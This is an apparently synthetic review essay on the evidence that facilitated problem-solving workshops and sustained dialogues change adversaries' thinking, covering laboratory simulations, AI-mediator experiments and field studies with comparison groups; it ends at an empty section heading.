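# Evidence on whether third-party facilitation changes adversarial experts' thinking

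## What facilitated workshops are meant to change

A problem-solving workshop is a small, private meeting in which members of hostile groups, acting unofficially, analyse their conflict and look for solutions together. A third-party facilitator, a person or team from neither side, runs the discussion without deciding its outcome. Since the 1960s, academics and former diplomats have organised such meetings for Greek and Turkish Cypriots, Israelis and Palestinians, and politicians from Northern Ireland, among others. Diplomats call official talks Track I, unofficial talks among people outside government Track II, and unofficial talks that include officials Track 1.5. When largely the same people keep meeting over months or years, practitioners call the series a sustained dialogue.

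The organisers hope that participants will go home thinking differently, and that some of the change will eventually reach policymakers. Checking whether this happens requires separate evidence on three questions: whether participants changed, whether the meeting caused the change, and whether the facilitator was responsible or the same people would have learned as much by talking informally without one.

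The method goes back to John Burton, an Australian scholar working in London. Kelman (2015) recalls in *The Development of Interactive Problem Solving* that Burton called it "controlled communication" and first applied it to the conflict between Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. Burton then recruited Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, for the third-party panel of an exercise on Cyprus in the autumn of 1966. Two Greek Cypriots and two Turkish Cypriots spent a week with six social scientists. At first the social scientists mostly asked for details, and later they introduced general models of conflict for the Cypriots to try applying to their own case. Burton wanted participants to reach a solution and relay it to the decision makers who had picked them, according to Rouhana (2000) in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*.

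Kelman applied the method to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict with more modest aims. In the workshops described in Kelman (1998), *Interactive Problem Solving*, influential people from both sides explore each other's perspective and generate ideas in non-binding talks, then take those ideas into political debate and decision-making at home. He insists that a workshop is neither a negotiation nor a substitute for one. Harold Saunders, who had worked on Henry Kissinger's Arab–Israeli shuttle diplomacy before leaving government in 1981, emphasized relationships and long series of meetings. Saunders, Diamond and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (a companion to Rouhana's chapter with the same main title), describe five stages: deciding to meet the enemy at all, airing grievances, examining one or two problems in depth, working out steps past the obstacles, and asking what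 to do outside the room. Saunders's own dialogue among Tajiks, which began in 1993 during their civil war, included more than 20 meetings over six years.

### A workshop from invitation to departure

Until 1990, each of Kelman's Israeli–Palestinian workshops was a self-contained event. The organisers invited three to six people from each side who had political influence but were not making official decisions at the time: members of parliament, journalists, academics who advised leaders, and retired diplomats and officers. Invitees had to accept that a negotiated solution was at least possible, and that the two sides would have equal standing in the room whatever the balance of power outside it. The third party consisted of two to four facilitators with academic posts. According to *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976), the academic setting is meant to give participants a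 new context, with norms that compete with those of the conflict.

Each side first meets the facilitators alone for four or five hours to voice its worries and practise thinking about the conflict in this way. The two sides then spend two and a half days together under the seven ground rules listed in *Interactive problem solving* (Kelman, 2010). Outside the room, nobody may attribute a remark to a participant, and nobody takes minutes. Participants focus on each other rather than on absent audiences. They analyse the conflict rather than accuse each other, and they treat it as a shared problem. Nobody expects an agreement. Both sides count as equals. The facilitators help the discussion along but propose no solutions and take no position on anyone else's.

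Participants first discuss their needs and fears, then ideas that might meet both sides' needs, and then the political and psychological obstacles those ideas would face at home. Kelman and Cohen distinguish three ways a facilitator can contribute. Theoretical inputs are concepts from conflict research that participants can apply to their own conflict. Content observations are comments on what people have said, such as a summary or a similarity nobody had mentioned. Process observations are comments on how the group is behaving at that moment, which are useful where the behaviour mirrors the larger conflict.

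In the chapter by Saunders and colleagues, Kelman recounts a meeting in the early 1980s at which Israelis and Palestinians spent the first day or so testing each other's sincerity. On the second day they turned to each side's basic needs, and the Palestinians said that any solution had to accept the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as their legitimate representative. The facilitators summarized this more generally as a need to choose one's own leaders and have others accept them. The Palestinians objected that the summary left out the PLO. The next day, during a discussion of obstacles to negotiation, the Palestinians remarked that they could easily reach agreement with non-Zionist Israelis like the ones in the room. The Israelis replied that they were loyal Zionists and listed their credentials. Each side thus discovered that the people it had come to trust belonged to the enemy's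 mainstream.

After a workshop, each participant goes home and decides alone what to pass on and to whom. Kelman and Cohen see a possible tension here, because what helps people to change may hinder them in carrying the change into policy. Seclusion and not holding office make it easier for participants to think aloud, but also mean that nobody in government has promised to listen.

Not all workshops follow this model. Rouhana surveyed the literature and found facilitators working at three quite different levels. Some facilitators have participants deal with their own anxieties, wounds and capacity to forgive. Others concentrate on how the individuals in the room treat and stereotype one another. Kelman's workshops mostly stay with the politics of the two societies and bring in personal matters where they help the analysis. Rouhana also complains that published accounts seldom make clear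 how directive the third party was or even what it asked participants to do. Two studies of "facilitation" may therefore have tested different things.

### From the room to the conflict

Rouhana, who ran a series of workshops with Kelman from 1990, is unusually blunt about how little his own field has demonstrated. He asks practitioners to separate a workshop's methods, its "microobjectives" (the changes it should produce in participants) and its "macrogoals" (the changes it should produce in the conflict), which they tend to present together. Two causal claims connect them. The first is that these methods produce the intended changes in participants, and the second is that such changes in a handful of people alter relations between whole societies.

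The claim about people can, at least in principle, be tested with ordinary social science methods such as experiments, interviews and transcript analysis. The claim about societies is much harder to test, since a dozen participants are a tiny fraction of those who shape a conflict, and wars, elections and shifts in power happen regardless of the workshop. Rouhana thinks practitioners should still have to explain the mechanism, so that others can at least judge whether it is plausible. He also warns against reports that move from saying trust grew between the participants to saying it grew between the two nations.

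A workshop can have a wider effect only if participants learn something new, retain it when they return to the conflict, and use it in what they say and do politically. In the early 1980s workshop, participants learned that the other side's mainstream contained serious negotiating partners. An Israeli participant would have retained this if he still saw Palestinian politics that way after the next bombing. He would have used it if he then said so to a minister or in a newspaper column.

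None of this follows automatically. Rouhana saw signs that participants in his own groups unlearned some things between meetings. A participant who remembers everything may still keep quiet, because people who show understanding for an enemy risk being accused of betrayal. Or he may repackage what he learned until little of it is left. Rouhana gives a mild example from the 1998 referendum campaign in Northern Ireland, in which a Unionist leader who supported the peace agreement talked to voters about "responsibility sharing" because it was more acceptable to them than "power sharing".

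The conditions also compound. Suppose, for illustration, that half of participants learn something important, half of those retain it, and half of those use it. Then only one participant in eight could influence anyone, but a questionnaire on the last afternoon would have counted four times as many successes.

### What counts as changed thinking

Rouhana describes three kinds of learning. Participants come to see the other side as a range of factions and opinions rather than a block, which he calls differentiation. They consider more of its needs and constraints when thinking about the conflict, a gain in cognitive complexity. They also see its members as human beings with intelligible motives. If all three happen, the group may generate options that neither side had considered. He adds that the evidence for these gains was anecdotal at the time of writing.

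This list does not include a changed mind about policy, and an example shows why. A retired Israeli general could come to the workshop on the PLO willing to consider a settlement with Jordan, or with local Palestinian leaders, but opposed to any talks with the PLO. Six different things could happen to him.

He could learn new information, such as that these Palestinians will not accept a process that bypasses the PLO. He could form a more accurate picture of the other side by seeing that Palestinians who talk of compromise belong to the national movement, though he may have thought they were isolated figures. He could feel empathy for people whose enemy decides who may speak for them. He could revise a belief, for instance that the PLO would use talks only to play for time. He could take home a new policy option, such as talks with a delegation that the PLO had approved but that did not formally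 belong to it. Finally, he could change his position and tell his former colleagues that Israel should negotiate with the PLO.

The information and the picture can change while the position stays the same. The general now knows what the Palestinians in the room want and how representative they are, and he still thinks that talking to the PLO would be a disaster. He may be more convinced than before, because his preferred policy relied on finding Palestinians who would bargain without the PLO, and he has just met several who will not. This need not be stubborn or irrational. His position also rests on other judgements (what the PLO would do with a state, what Israel could survive if he were wrong), and a frank conversation about needs may leave those unchanged. Kelman would have learned the same facts from these exchanges, but he concluded that talks between the two mainstreams were both necessary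 and possible.

So a study showing that participants are better informed about the other side gives little reason to expect new policy advice from them. Not every practitioner would count the general as a failure, though. Saunders and colleagues say that dialogue is meant to produce insight and a redefinition of the problem, not a written agreement. That aim is defensible, since a government that reads its adversary correctly may avoid a blunder without changing any of its goals. But "the workshop changed their thinking" has no definite meaning until someone says which change they mean.

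### Would they have changed anyway?

Suppose the general does change his position. To credit the workshop, we would need to know what he would have thought by the same date if he had stayed home. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group of similar people who did not attend.

It is hard to find similar experts to compare with workshop participants, because people who agree to spend several days with the enemy are not a random sample. Kelman's organisers also deliberately selected people who were open to a negotiated settlement. Rouhana observes that many participants had begun to see the enemy as human long before they attended. If they are more conciliatory afterwards than colleagues who never went, the difference may have existed before the workshop. Selecting participants for their influence makes their later careers hard to interpret too.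 If they become ministers or negotiators, the workshop may have prepared them for the job, or its organisers may have been good at spotting people who were already likely to advance.

But selection can also make a workshop's effect look too small. People who arrive open-minded have less room to change their views, so comparing those views before and after may show a smaller effect than the same meeting would have on sceptics. Sceptics might instead resist changing their minds. We can learn little about either possibility from studying willing participants.

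Assigning workshop places at random would deal with most of this, but organisers rarely do it with real political figures. Rouhana explains that influential people resent being experimental subjects, questionnaires intrude on the discussion, and research records threaten the confidentiality that makes the discussion possible. He suggests using students and simulated conflicts instead, though the results may not carry over to real ones.

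Outside events remain a rival explanation for changes in attitude even when a study has a comparison group. Rouhana cites a study by Bargal and Bar, who compared Arab and Jewish high school students in workshops with students who had not taken part, for each year from 1984 to 1988. Attitudes moved in a favourable direction in some years and an unfavourable one in others. Bargal and Bar concluded that the swings might have more to do with the major political events of the period than with the workshops. They also doubted that their questionnaires had captured the full depth of the change, so the study is not clear evidence against the method. But a researcher who had looked at only one of the favourable years would have concluded that the workshops succeeded. The passage of time raises a related worry, especially for dialogues that run for years, because experts read, change jobs and reconsider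 their views whether or not they take part in a dialogue.

### The facilitator and the company

Even a clear effect of the workshop would not show how much the facilitator contributed, because participants also get a quiet place, permission to talk to the enemy, well-chosen company, and several days together with shared meals. Social psychologists have long studied contact between hostile groups, and Rouhana lists conditions under which it tends to improve attitudes: equal status, support from institutions on both sides, common goals, and dependence on each other to reach them. An organiser can do much to create these conditions by choosing the participants and venue well, before any facilitation begins.

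In December 1991, senior politicians from Protestant and Catholic parties in Northern Ireland met for two and a half days in Des Moines, Iowa, and agreed that the region should have a bill of rights. Joseph Montville, who describes the meeting in the chapter by Saunders and colleagues, credits careful facilitation with turning a technical discussion into one about underlying human needs. He also says that the process "flowered" in a hotel hospitality suite, where the politicians talked into the early hours. One Protestant participant said that such events were his only chance to see a certain Catholic colleague. Montville may be right about both, but we cannot tell from his account how much the politicians would have achieved through the informal talks alone.

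The problem is sharper for meetings with no outsider. A co-host is an institution from one of the two sides that organises or chairs a meeting with an institution from the other. The Dartmouth Conference, a dialogue between American and Soviet (later Russian) citizens that began in 1960, has always worked this way, with senior participants from each side as co-chairs. So has a Sino-American dialogue that the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, started in 1986. Saunders uses these cases to argue against academics who define the field as requiring an impartial third party. He prefers to think of the third-party role as a set of functions, which the co-chairs performed at Dartmouth: setting the agenda, enforcing ground rules, summing up what the group has learned, and reporting to governments where appropriate.

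This is a good argument for holding co-hosted meetings, but it also limits what anyone can infer from them about third parties. If Dartmouth changed minds, it did so without an outside chair, which supports sustained contact under sensible rules and, if anything, suggests that a third party is unnecessary. If it changed none, an outsider might still have done better. Either result is only indirect evidence about third-party facilitation, because it rests on the assumption that it doesn't matter who performs the functions.

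There is some reason to doubt that assumption. Saunders himself notes that in early sessions the two sides often cannot look each other in the eye and speak mainly to the third party. When Kelman's team left the PLO out of its summary, the Palestinians could correct an outsider's wording. Had an Israeli co-chair made the same omission, they might well have taken it as a bargaining move. These mechanisms are plausible, but they are not yet evidence. Testing them would mean keeping the participants, the agenda and the hours the same and changing only who runs the discussion, or how.

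## Laboratory simulations that vary the facilitator's role

By the early 1980s, organisers had tried facilitated problem-solving in companies, towns and international conflicts. *Third Party Consultation as a Method of Intergroup Conflict Resolution*, a 1983 review of that work, called the applications promising but the theory rudimentary and the research insufficiently rigorous. Laboratory studies can be more rigorous because researchers can give every pair the same dispute, recruit everyone from one pool, assign participants to treatments at random, and change only the procedure. An outside event that shifts opinion, such as a war or an election, would then affect every group.

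Laboratory simulations have come closest to isolating the effect of facilitation, but experimenters have used "facilitation" to mean quite different things. Some changed the instructions that the two sides followed when they talked, others changed how the sides prepared, and only a few added, removed or replaced a third party. The studies that changed the third party provide direct evidence on whether the facilitator matters, while the rest provide evidence about techniques that a facilitator might use.

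### Bargaining and problem solving over Jerusalem

In *Three Models of Conflict Resolution*, Cross and Rosenthal (1999) report the experiment most similar to Kelman's workshops. They paired Jewish students with Arab students to discuss the dispute over Jerusalem, and each pair followed one of three models. Distributive bargaining treats a dispute as a fixed quantity to divide, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Integrative bargaining looks for trades in which each side gives up what it values less. Interactive problem solving is Kelman's workshop method.

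For example, a distributive pair might haggle over who gets which neighbourhood. An integrative pair might exchange control of a district for guaranteed access to a holy site. A problem-solving pair might start with what each community fears would happen if the other ran the city.

As Cross and Rosenthal predicted, the problem-solving students ended up the least pessimistic about the conflict, and their attitudes towards members of the other group improved the most. This is good evidence that the way people talk about a conflict affects how they feel about it afterwards. The study is also more realistic than most role play, because the students had a real connection to one side of a real dispute.

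The finding has less to do with facilitators than it may seem. All three groups followed a method, and none simply talked, so the experiment compares problem solving with bargaining, not with ordinary conversation. The ranking could arise because problem solving makes people more hopeful or because bargaining makes them less so. If bargaining is the cause, organisers should avoid mock negotiations, which hardly requires a trained outsider. Cross and Rosenthal also varied the model of discussion, which a co-chair could enforce as well as a third party. Saunders could therefore cite the experiment in defence of co-chaired dialogues as easily as Kelman could in defence of his workshops.

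Students who became less pessimistic during the experiment did not necessarily understand the dispute better. Pessimism about a conflict is a kind of forecast, and a more hopeful forecast may be less accurate. In July 2000, a year after the article appeared, Israeli and Palestinian leaders met at Camp David and failed to reach a settlement, with Jerusalem among the main obstacles. Warmer attitudes towards Arabs or Jews as people are valuable in themselves, but they are not the same as a new policy option or a changed position. Students asked to explore the other side's needs may also guess which answers the researchers are hoping for.

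### Preparing for a negotiation about values

Some disputes are hard to settle because the parties differ in their values as well as their interests. Druckman, Broome and Korper (1988), in *Value Differences and Conflict Resolution*, compared three approaches to a simulated negotiation over such a dispute. In the "values-first" condition, pairs dealt with their differences in values before negotiating. In the "interests-first" condition, they focused on their interests and kept these separate from their values. In the third condition, the interests followed directly from the values, and the pairs did no exercises beforehand to understand those values.

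Pairs in the first two conditions resolved more issues than pairs in the third, and their view of the negotiating climate improved more. The two groups reached these results differently, since the values-first pairs were more cooperative in discussing their initial positions. But nearly opposite kinds of preparation both helped, so airing deep differences, which many workshop organisers consider central to the method, was apparently useful for reaching agreement but not necessary.

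*Mediating value conflicts*, a later work from Leiden University, attributes the benefit of preparation to the content of the exercises: parties who have already discussed their values can separate them from the resources at stake, and so negotiate about the resources more easily. The same work cites a 2012 experiment by Kouzakova and colleagues, who found that people felt less personally involved and saw more common ground when a similar disagreement was presented as one about interests. This finding fits the success of the interests-first pairs.

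Druckman and Broome suspected a simpler explanation, that people who do exercises together get to know each other and may come to like each other. In a follow-up, Druckman and Broome (1991) varied familiarity and liking separately, using a simulated conflict between groups resembling the Greek and Turkish communities in Cyprus. In the first experiment, which examined expectations before a negotiation, liking affected how far participants expected the positions to move, how they saw the opponent, and what strategies they prepared. Familiarity mainly affected whether they thought the situation favoured agreement. In the second experiment, participants negotiated, and reducing either familiarity or liking made them less willing to compromise. Druckman and Broome concluded that their earlier "facilitation" effect may have come from the combination of the two.

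This candid follow-up makes the 1988 experiment harder to cite as evidence for facilitators. The exercises may have worked mainly by letting participants get to know each other, which Northern Ireland's politicians could do in a hotel hospitality suite. A facilitator might still build familiarity and goodwill faster and more reliably than chance meetings would, especially between people who would otherwise avoid each other. Testing that would require a comparison group that spent the same hours together without exercises.

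### Agreement without a change of mind

In *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2006) distinguish mediators who help the parties communicate, those who formulate possible agreements, and those who manipulate the parties through rewards or sanctions. Their book combines records of international crises from 1918 to 2001 with simulated negotiations based on a crisis between Ecuador and Peru.

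An earlier article with the same main title, by Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), reports the main experimental results. Mediation made agreement more likely, shortened the simulated crises and left the parties more satisfied with the outcome. The manipulative style was more likely to produce a good outcome than the facilitative style, which the researchers describe as more restrictive.

Forceful mediators can secure an agreement by changing the parties' incentives without changing their minds, so their success in these simulations doesn't show that they are better at changing minds. Suppose a negotiator for Ecuador believes a strip of border land belongs to his country by right, and the mediator offers aid worth more to his government than the land. He signs, and may even be satisfied with the deal, but his beliefs about Peru are the same as they were that morning. Academics running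 unofficial workshops can't use this style, though it was the most effective in these simulations, because they have no aid to offer and no sanctions to threaten.

Facilitation looks better in the historical record. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) analysed how mediators had behaved in crises over the same period, 1918–2001. Manipulation had the strongest effect on reaching a formal agreement, as in the laboratory, but facilitation did most to improve the prospects of a lasting reduction in tension. Mediators were not assigned to these crises at random, however. States with money and armies can choose which crises to enter, and mediators who can only talk may get the cases in which the parties were already willing to listen. Still, the simulations leave out the outcome on which facilitators seem to do best, because the parties to a simulated crisis have no later relationship to measure.

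### Taking the mediator away

Researchers have recently returned to experiments on third parties to find out whether artificial intelligence can mediate. The experiments that include a group with no mediator are the most useful for testing whether a facilitator matters. In one of these, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 Americans online to play the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer claims to have received the wrong jersey and wants a refund, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a nasty review of the other. A language model, GPT-4o, played every buyer, which the researchers told the sellers only at the end. Sellers had either no mediator, an untrained human mediator recruited from the same website, or an AI mediator built on versions of GPT-5.

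The pairs failed to reach a deal in 54% of the unmediated disputes, 58% of those with a human mediator and 47% of those with an AI mediator. Chance could easily produce differences this large. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that a human mediator could have an effect anywhere from lowering the failure rate by 15 percentage points to raising it by 22. The researchers would have needed nearly 400 disputes in each condition to reliably detect a true difference of ten points, but they had between 50 and 59. The result is therefore only weak evidence that mediators make no difference to agreement, but it also doesn't support the view that a well-meaning mediator's presence is enough.

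Sellers' messages did become less negative after the AI mediator intervened. Hale and Gratch had another language model score the sellers' messages just before and just after each intervention. Because people often calm down after an outburst without any intervention, the researchers also compared messages before and after the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI mediator's messages, but it did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages or at the comparison points in the unmediated disputes. The model's scores correlated moderately with human ratings of anger (0.58) but hardly at all with ratings of fear (0.03), one of the three emotions in the combined score. They also didn't measure whether the sellers changed their views of the buyers.

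The AI also suggested trade-offs more often than the human mediators did, at 38% of its opportunities to speak compared with 7% of theirs. The human mediators typically told both sides that they would have to compromise, while the AI would set out two complete deals, such as a full refund if the buyer paid for return shipping, or a partial refund with both reviews updated. When buyer and seller cared about different things, there was some sign that AI mediation led to deals with a higher combined value than human mediation did (p = 0.056, just short of the usual threshold). Hale and Gratch think the suggested trades may explain this but say that only further studies could confirm it.

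If they are right, the benefit came from mediators proposing solutions, which Kelman's ground rules forbid. The mediators could also see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, information that no delegation would give an outsider. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the kind of facilitation that workshops use, and better evidence about the value of having someone who knows what both sides want and is allowed to say so.

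Other studies compare human mediators with automated ones and have no unmediated group. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for a simulated quarrel between roommates by talking to either an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes. Before and after, they rated how ready they were to understand the other person. That measure is closer to changed thinking than a count of deals, but ten minutes of thinking about one's roommate might raise it without any mediator. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) randomly paired members of two groups in actual conflict, one from each group, to build a story together. The researchers predicted that anger and willingness to compromise would improve with either kind of mediator, but the shared task could explain such an improvement as well as the mediation could.

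### From students to senior experts

None of these participants resembles a retired general or a former nuclear negotiator. The sellers in Hale and Gratch's study could earn at most three extra dollars from a good deal. A student who concedes half of Jerusalem in a simulation loses nothing, while an expert who suggests the same concession may lose access to the officials he advises. Low stakes should make both attitudes and agreements easier to shift, so effects may be larger in the laboratory than among experts.

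Experiments can involve real stakes. McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, randomly assigned third parties and people with real disputes to different procedures at a community mediation centre. In some cases the third party could only mediate, and in others arbitration could follow. But the disputants were deciding for themselves and did not report to a ministry.

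Prior knowledge could make participants either more or less likely to change their minds. A student may learn a great deal from a single conversation because they may never have heard an intelligent person from the other side explain how they see the conflict, whereas a specialist has read the other side's speeches for twenty years and has a rebuttal ready for most of them. But Rouhana argues that workshop participants have both the motivation and the ability to process complicated political information, which are the conditions under which people weigh an argument carefully. He also thinks that hearing the other side at first hand is useful even to a party with plenty of resources for studying it. Experts might therefore change their minds less often than students, but for better reasons. The simulations cannot settle this, and studies that record real experts' beliefs before and after a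 discussion are better evidence.

Loyalty is harder to simulate. A participant playing a Greek Cypriot can drop the role when the session ends, and even the Jewish and Arab students in Cross and Rosenthal's pairs represented only themselves. An expert in a delegation has colleagues watching him, so a questionnaire may not show whether he has learned nothing or is keeping what he learned to himself.

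The simulations are also short, so they can show an immediate effect but not whether people would unlearn it between meetings, as some of Rouhana's participants did, particularly when relations between their societies were at their worst. A real effect that lasts only an afternoon may be useless to a government. Repeated meetings might also build up effects that a single session is too short to produce, so the simulations could either overstate or understate the effect of facilitation.

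The finding most likely to hold for professionals as well as students is that problem solving gets people to speak more openly than distributive bargaining does. People asked to bargain have a reason to conceal what they would settle for. Professionals have more to conceal than students and more practice at concealing it, so asking them to bargain may reduce their openness even more. It is much less certain that greater openness would also make professionals less pessimistic, because their pessimism may rest on things they know about their own governments.

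Familiarity could plausibly help at the first meetings of a new dialogue, when the participants are strangers, but it should help less among people who have been meeting at conferences for a decade. Liking seems less likely to help. An expert who likes his counterpart may interpret what she says more generously, but that doesn't give either of them the authority to compromise.

The finding that manipulative mediators are good at producing agreements has the best outside support, because Beardsley and colleagues found the same pattern in historical crises, where real governments made the decisions. It is also the least useful finding for the organiser of an unofficial workshop, who has nothing to bargain with.

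## Workshops compared with groups that did not attend

Studies of real workshops are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their participants live with the conflict and return to it afterwards. Researchers usually compare the attitudes of people who attended with those of similar people who did not. Nearly all the participants have been students, schoolchildren or ordinary citizens rather than experts.

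This evidence is scarcer than the large literature on contact between groups might suggest. Asimovic, Ditlmann and Samii (2024), in *Estimating the effect of intergroup contact over years*, point out that less than 3% of the 515 studies in a well-known statistical summary of that literature involved groups in conflict. In a later summary of programmes outside the laboratory, only 11 of the 129 samples, from five programmes, came from conflict settings. More than a third of the effects in those settings were nil or negative, and none of the studies assigned participants at random.

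### What the comparison group subtracts

Suppose researchers ask people how far they trust the other side, on a scale from 1 to 7. Workshop participants average 4.0 beforehand and 4.6 afterwards. People who did not attend average 4.1 and 4.4 on the same dates. The participants' average rose by 0.6, but the other group's rose by 0.3 without a workshop, so the estimated effect of the workshop is the difference, 0.3. Surveying only the participants would have given an estimate of 0.6. Surveying both groups only at the end would have given 0.2 (4.6 − 4.4), because the participants started slightly lower.

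This estimate assumes that the participants' scores would also have risen by 0.3 if they had not attended, though the two groups can start at different levels. Nobody can check the assumption directly. Researchers can look at whether the two groups' scores moved together in the years before the workshop, but that takes several earlier surveys, which an organiser who fills the last places a fortnight before the event won't have.

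If the assumption is wrong, the estimated effect can be too large or too small. People may sign up for a dialogue because they are already reconsidering their views, and might have reached 4.6 without it. Participants may also talk to friends in the comparison group, who then become more trusting too, so the subtraction removes part of the workshop's real effect.

The same calculation can indicate that a workshop helped even when participants' trust in the other side fell. In a year of riots, participants' trust might fall from 4.0 to 3.8 while trust among people who stayed at home falls from 4.1 to 3.6. Participants' trust fell by 0.2 and the others' by 0.5, so the estimated effect is again 0.3. An organiser with only the participants' questionnaires would conclude that the workshop had done harm.

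### A year after a Sri Lankan workshop

Sri Lanka's government and Tamil separatists fought a civil war, with truces, from 1983 to 2009. Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, studied an intensive four-day workshop there that brought members of different ethnic groups together. A year after the workshop, participants showed more empathy towards members of the other ethnicity than two control groups did, and donated more money to help poor children of that ethnicity.

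The delay makes this finding much more interesting than a questionnaire on the last afternoon would be, when participants are sitting among new friends and know what the organisers hope to read. A year later both pressures are weaker, and twelve months of news and contact with relatives and neighbours could have weakened the effect of a four-day workshop. The donations also make politeness a less likely explanation, because giving money away costs participants something and ticking a box about empathy does not.

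The comparison's weak point is that the participants may have been more sympathetic to the other side from the start. The researchers presumably did not assign people to the workshop at random, since Svensson and Brounéus (2013), in *Dialogue and interethnic trust*, describe their own later study as the first to test a dialogue process by random assignment amid political tension and ethnic violence. The donations cannot rule out this initial difference, because someone who was kinder to begin with would probably score higher on empathy and also give more to poor children.

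Having two control groups can help if the groups differ in prior sympathy. People who wanted to attend but couldn't are likely to be about as sympathetic as those who went, while people who never had the chance may be less so. If participants outscore both groups by a similar margin, prior sympathy becomes a less convincing explanation, though the same pattern could appear if whoever selected the participants was a good judge of character. The long delay adds another risk, because former participants who have turned against the idea may be the hardest to find a year later.

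Even if the workshop caused the whole difference, that difference was in feelings rather than policy views. A Sinhalese participant could pity poor Tamil children, give generously, and still oppose any self-government for Tamil areas. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that goodwill can last a year after participants return home, which most workshop organisers cannot show, but it provides little evidence about political positions.

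### Good years and bad years

In Bargal and Bar's five-year study of Arab and Jewish high school students, published in 1992, attitudes improved in some years and worsened in others. Bargal and Bar suspected that political events caused the variation. The study's last year, 1988, was the first full year of a Palestinian uprising that had begun in December 1987.

How good their explanation is depends on which measure went up and down. If the participants' own scores did, politics is an obvious possible cause, and the students who had not taken part should show similar swings. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would then remove the effect of politics and might leave a fairly steady effect of the workshops, as in the invented year of riots.

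If participants did better than the comparison students in one year and worse in the next, an event that shifted both groups equally cannot explain the change in the gap. To explain it, an event must have affected the workshop students differently, which could easily happen. A student who spends the week of a bombing arguing with people from the other side may come home angrier than a classmate who only watched the news. Another may come home calmer after hearing someone from the other side condemn the bombing.

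In that case, whether the workshop helps or hurts depends on politics, so politics is not really a rival explanation. The lesson for an organiser is then to prepare for bad news or postpone. It would be fair to say that the workshop hardly mattered only if both groups shifted together.

It is also easy to explain five yearly results in hindsight. Every year of Israeli politics in the 1980s included both encouraging and alarming events, so anyone who already knows the results can find an event to match each one. Recruitment and staff may also have changed from year to year, and small groups of teenagers will differ by chance. Researchers could test the explanation better by predicting in advance which events should matter and in which direction, or by comparing groups that met just before and just after one of those events. It is reasonable to guess that politics mattered more than the workshops,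 but five results are too few to establish it.

### Drawing lots for places

Choosing who attends by lottery should divide keen and reluctant people about evenly between the two groups. Svensson and Brounéus used a lottery to fill places on a two-term programme at Addis Ababa University in Ethiopia in 2009–10, which followed Saunders's Sustained Dialogue method. They drew lots separately within categories of students so that the groups would have a similar make-up. Immediately after the programme, 716 participants and non-participants answered a survey about their attitudes and played a trust game. In the standard version of this game, one player decides how much money to give another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the recipient decides how much to give back.

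Participants expressed more trust and less mistrust towards people of other ethnic origins in the survey than non-participants did, but they were neither more trusting nor more trustworthy in the game. They also attached more importance to ethnic identity than non-participants did and were more likely to feel that others discriminated against them.

The survey and game results may differ for at least two reasons. After two terms of dialogue, students know which answers count as progress, and this may have influenced their survey responses. Or their trust may have been real but concerned something that a game for money doesn't measure, such as whether a classmate from another group will listen to a complaint. Either way, the difference is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on questionnaires alone. The Sri Lankan results are more reassuring because participants' attitudes were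 consistent with their donations, although donating to poor children doesn't require trust in adults.

Svensson and Brounéus call the findings on identity and discrimination "somewhat counter-intuitive". The findings don't necessarily mean that the dialogue failed, because students who spend months comparing their experiences with those of other groups may learn, correctly, that some of them are treated worse. Saunders's method also includes a stage for airing grievances, which is likely to leave some participants feeling more aggrieved. Because the result comes from a randomised trial, it still gives organisers good reason not to expect dialogue only to calm people down.

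*Does reconciliation prevent future atrocities?* (Lonergan, 2017), a report for the United States Institute of Peace, describes another randomised experiment at the University of Colombo. The experiment tested whether a programme on reconciliation between individuals, which presumably brought members of the different groups together, changed attitudes linked to the risk of mass violence. Lonergan concluded that the programme's effect may have been limited because it was short and there was a risk of selection bias.

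Selection bias can affect even an experiment that assigns places by lottery. A lottery makes those who attend comparable with those who don't, but it can only choose among people willing to enter it. Like Kelman's hand-picked participants, they may already be open-minded and have little room to change. The two groups can also become less comparable if people drop out after the lottery. Lonergan also mentions that it is hard to write survey questions that measure such attitudes accurately, which could hide a real effect. Her result is therefore a warning about short programmes for willing students, but only weak evidence against workshops in general.

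Asimovic and colleagues ran into several of these problems. They worked with a sports league in Israel that brings together Jewish-Israeli and Arab-Palestinian children, most of them aged 10 to 13. Each team trains weekly with its own group and meets a partner team from the other group five to eight times a season. Over five seasons, the researchers randomly assigned 138 applicants to a team or a waiting list. After one season, they could not confirm any effect on how the children regarded the other group or on what the researchers call ingroup regulation, which includes objecting when someone on one's own side is aggressive towards the other.

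That last measure is a children's version of what organisers want from experts, which is that they use what they have learned among their own side. But 138 children are too few to show that the league had no effect. By a rough calculation, even with equal groups and no dropouts, the researchers could reliably have detected only an effect large enough to lift the average participant above about two-thirds of the control group. Nine children from the waiting list also joined the league, usually because a coach or teacher particularly wanted them, which would have made any effect even harder to detect.

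The league was also meant to work over several years, but the lottery could not test this. Organisers often admitted children from the waiting list after one season because it seemed unfair to keep them out, which left no comparison group. Organisers of adult dialogues would face the same problem if they shared this concern. To study longer membership, the researchers combined the trial with a survey of 645 participants, some of whom had been in the league for up to three years. They estimated that longer membership benefited Jewish-Israeli children, particularly boys, but found no clear benefit for Arab-Palestinian children.

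This finding gives some support to repeated meetings, but the evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, because it assumes that the survey sample did not differ from the trial sample in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Children who are still playing after three years may be the ones who enjoyed meeting the other team.

Asimovic and colleagues had expected the Arab-Palestinian children to change less than the other group. Many programmes stress what people have in common, but earlier research suggests that members of a minority would rather talk about injustice, while members of a majority want the minority to like and accept them. An average across both sides can therefore hide the fact that a programme works on only one of them.

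### Five hours without the other side

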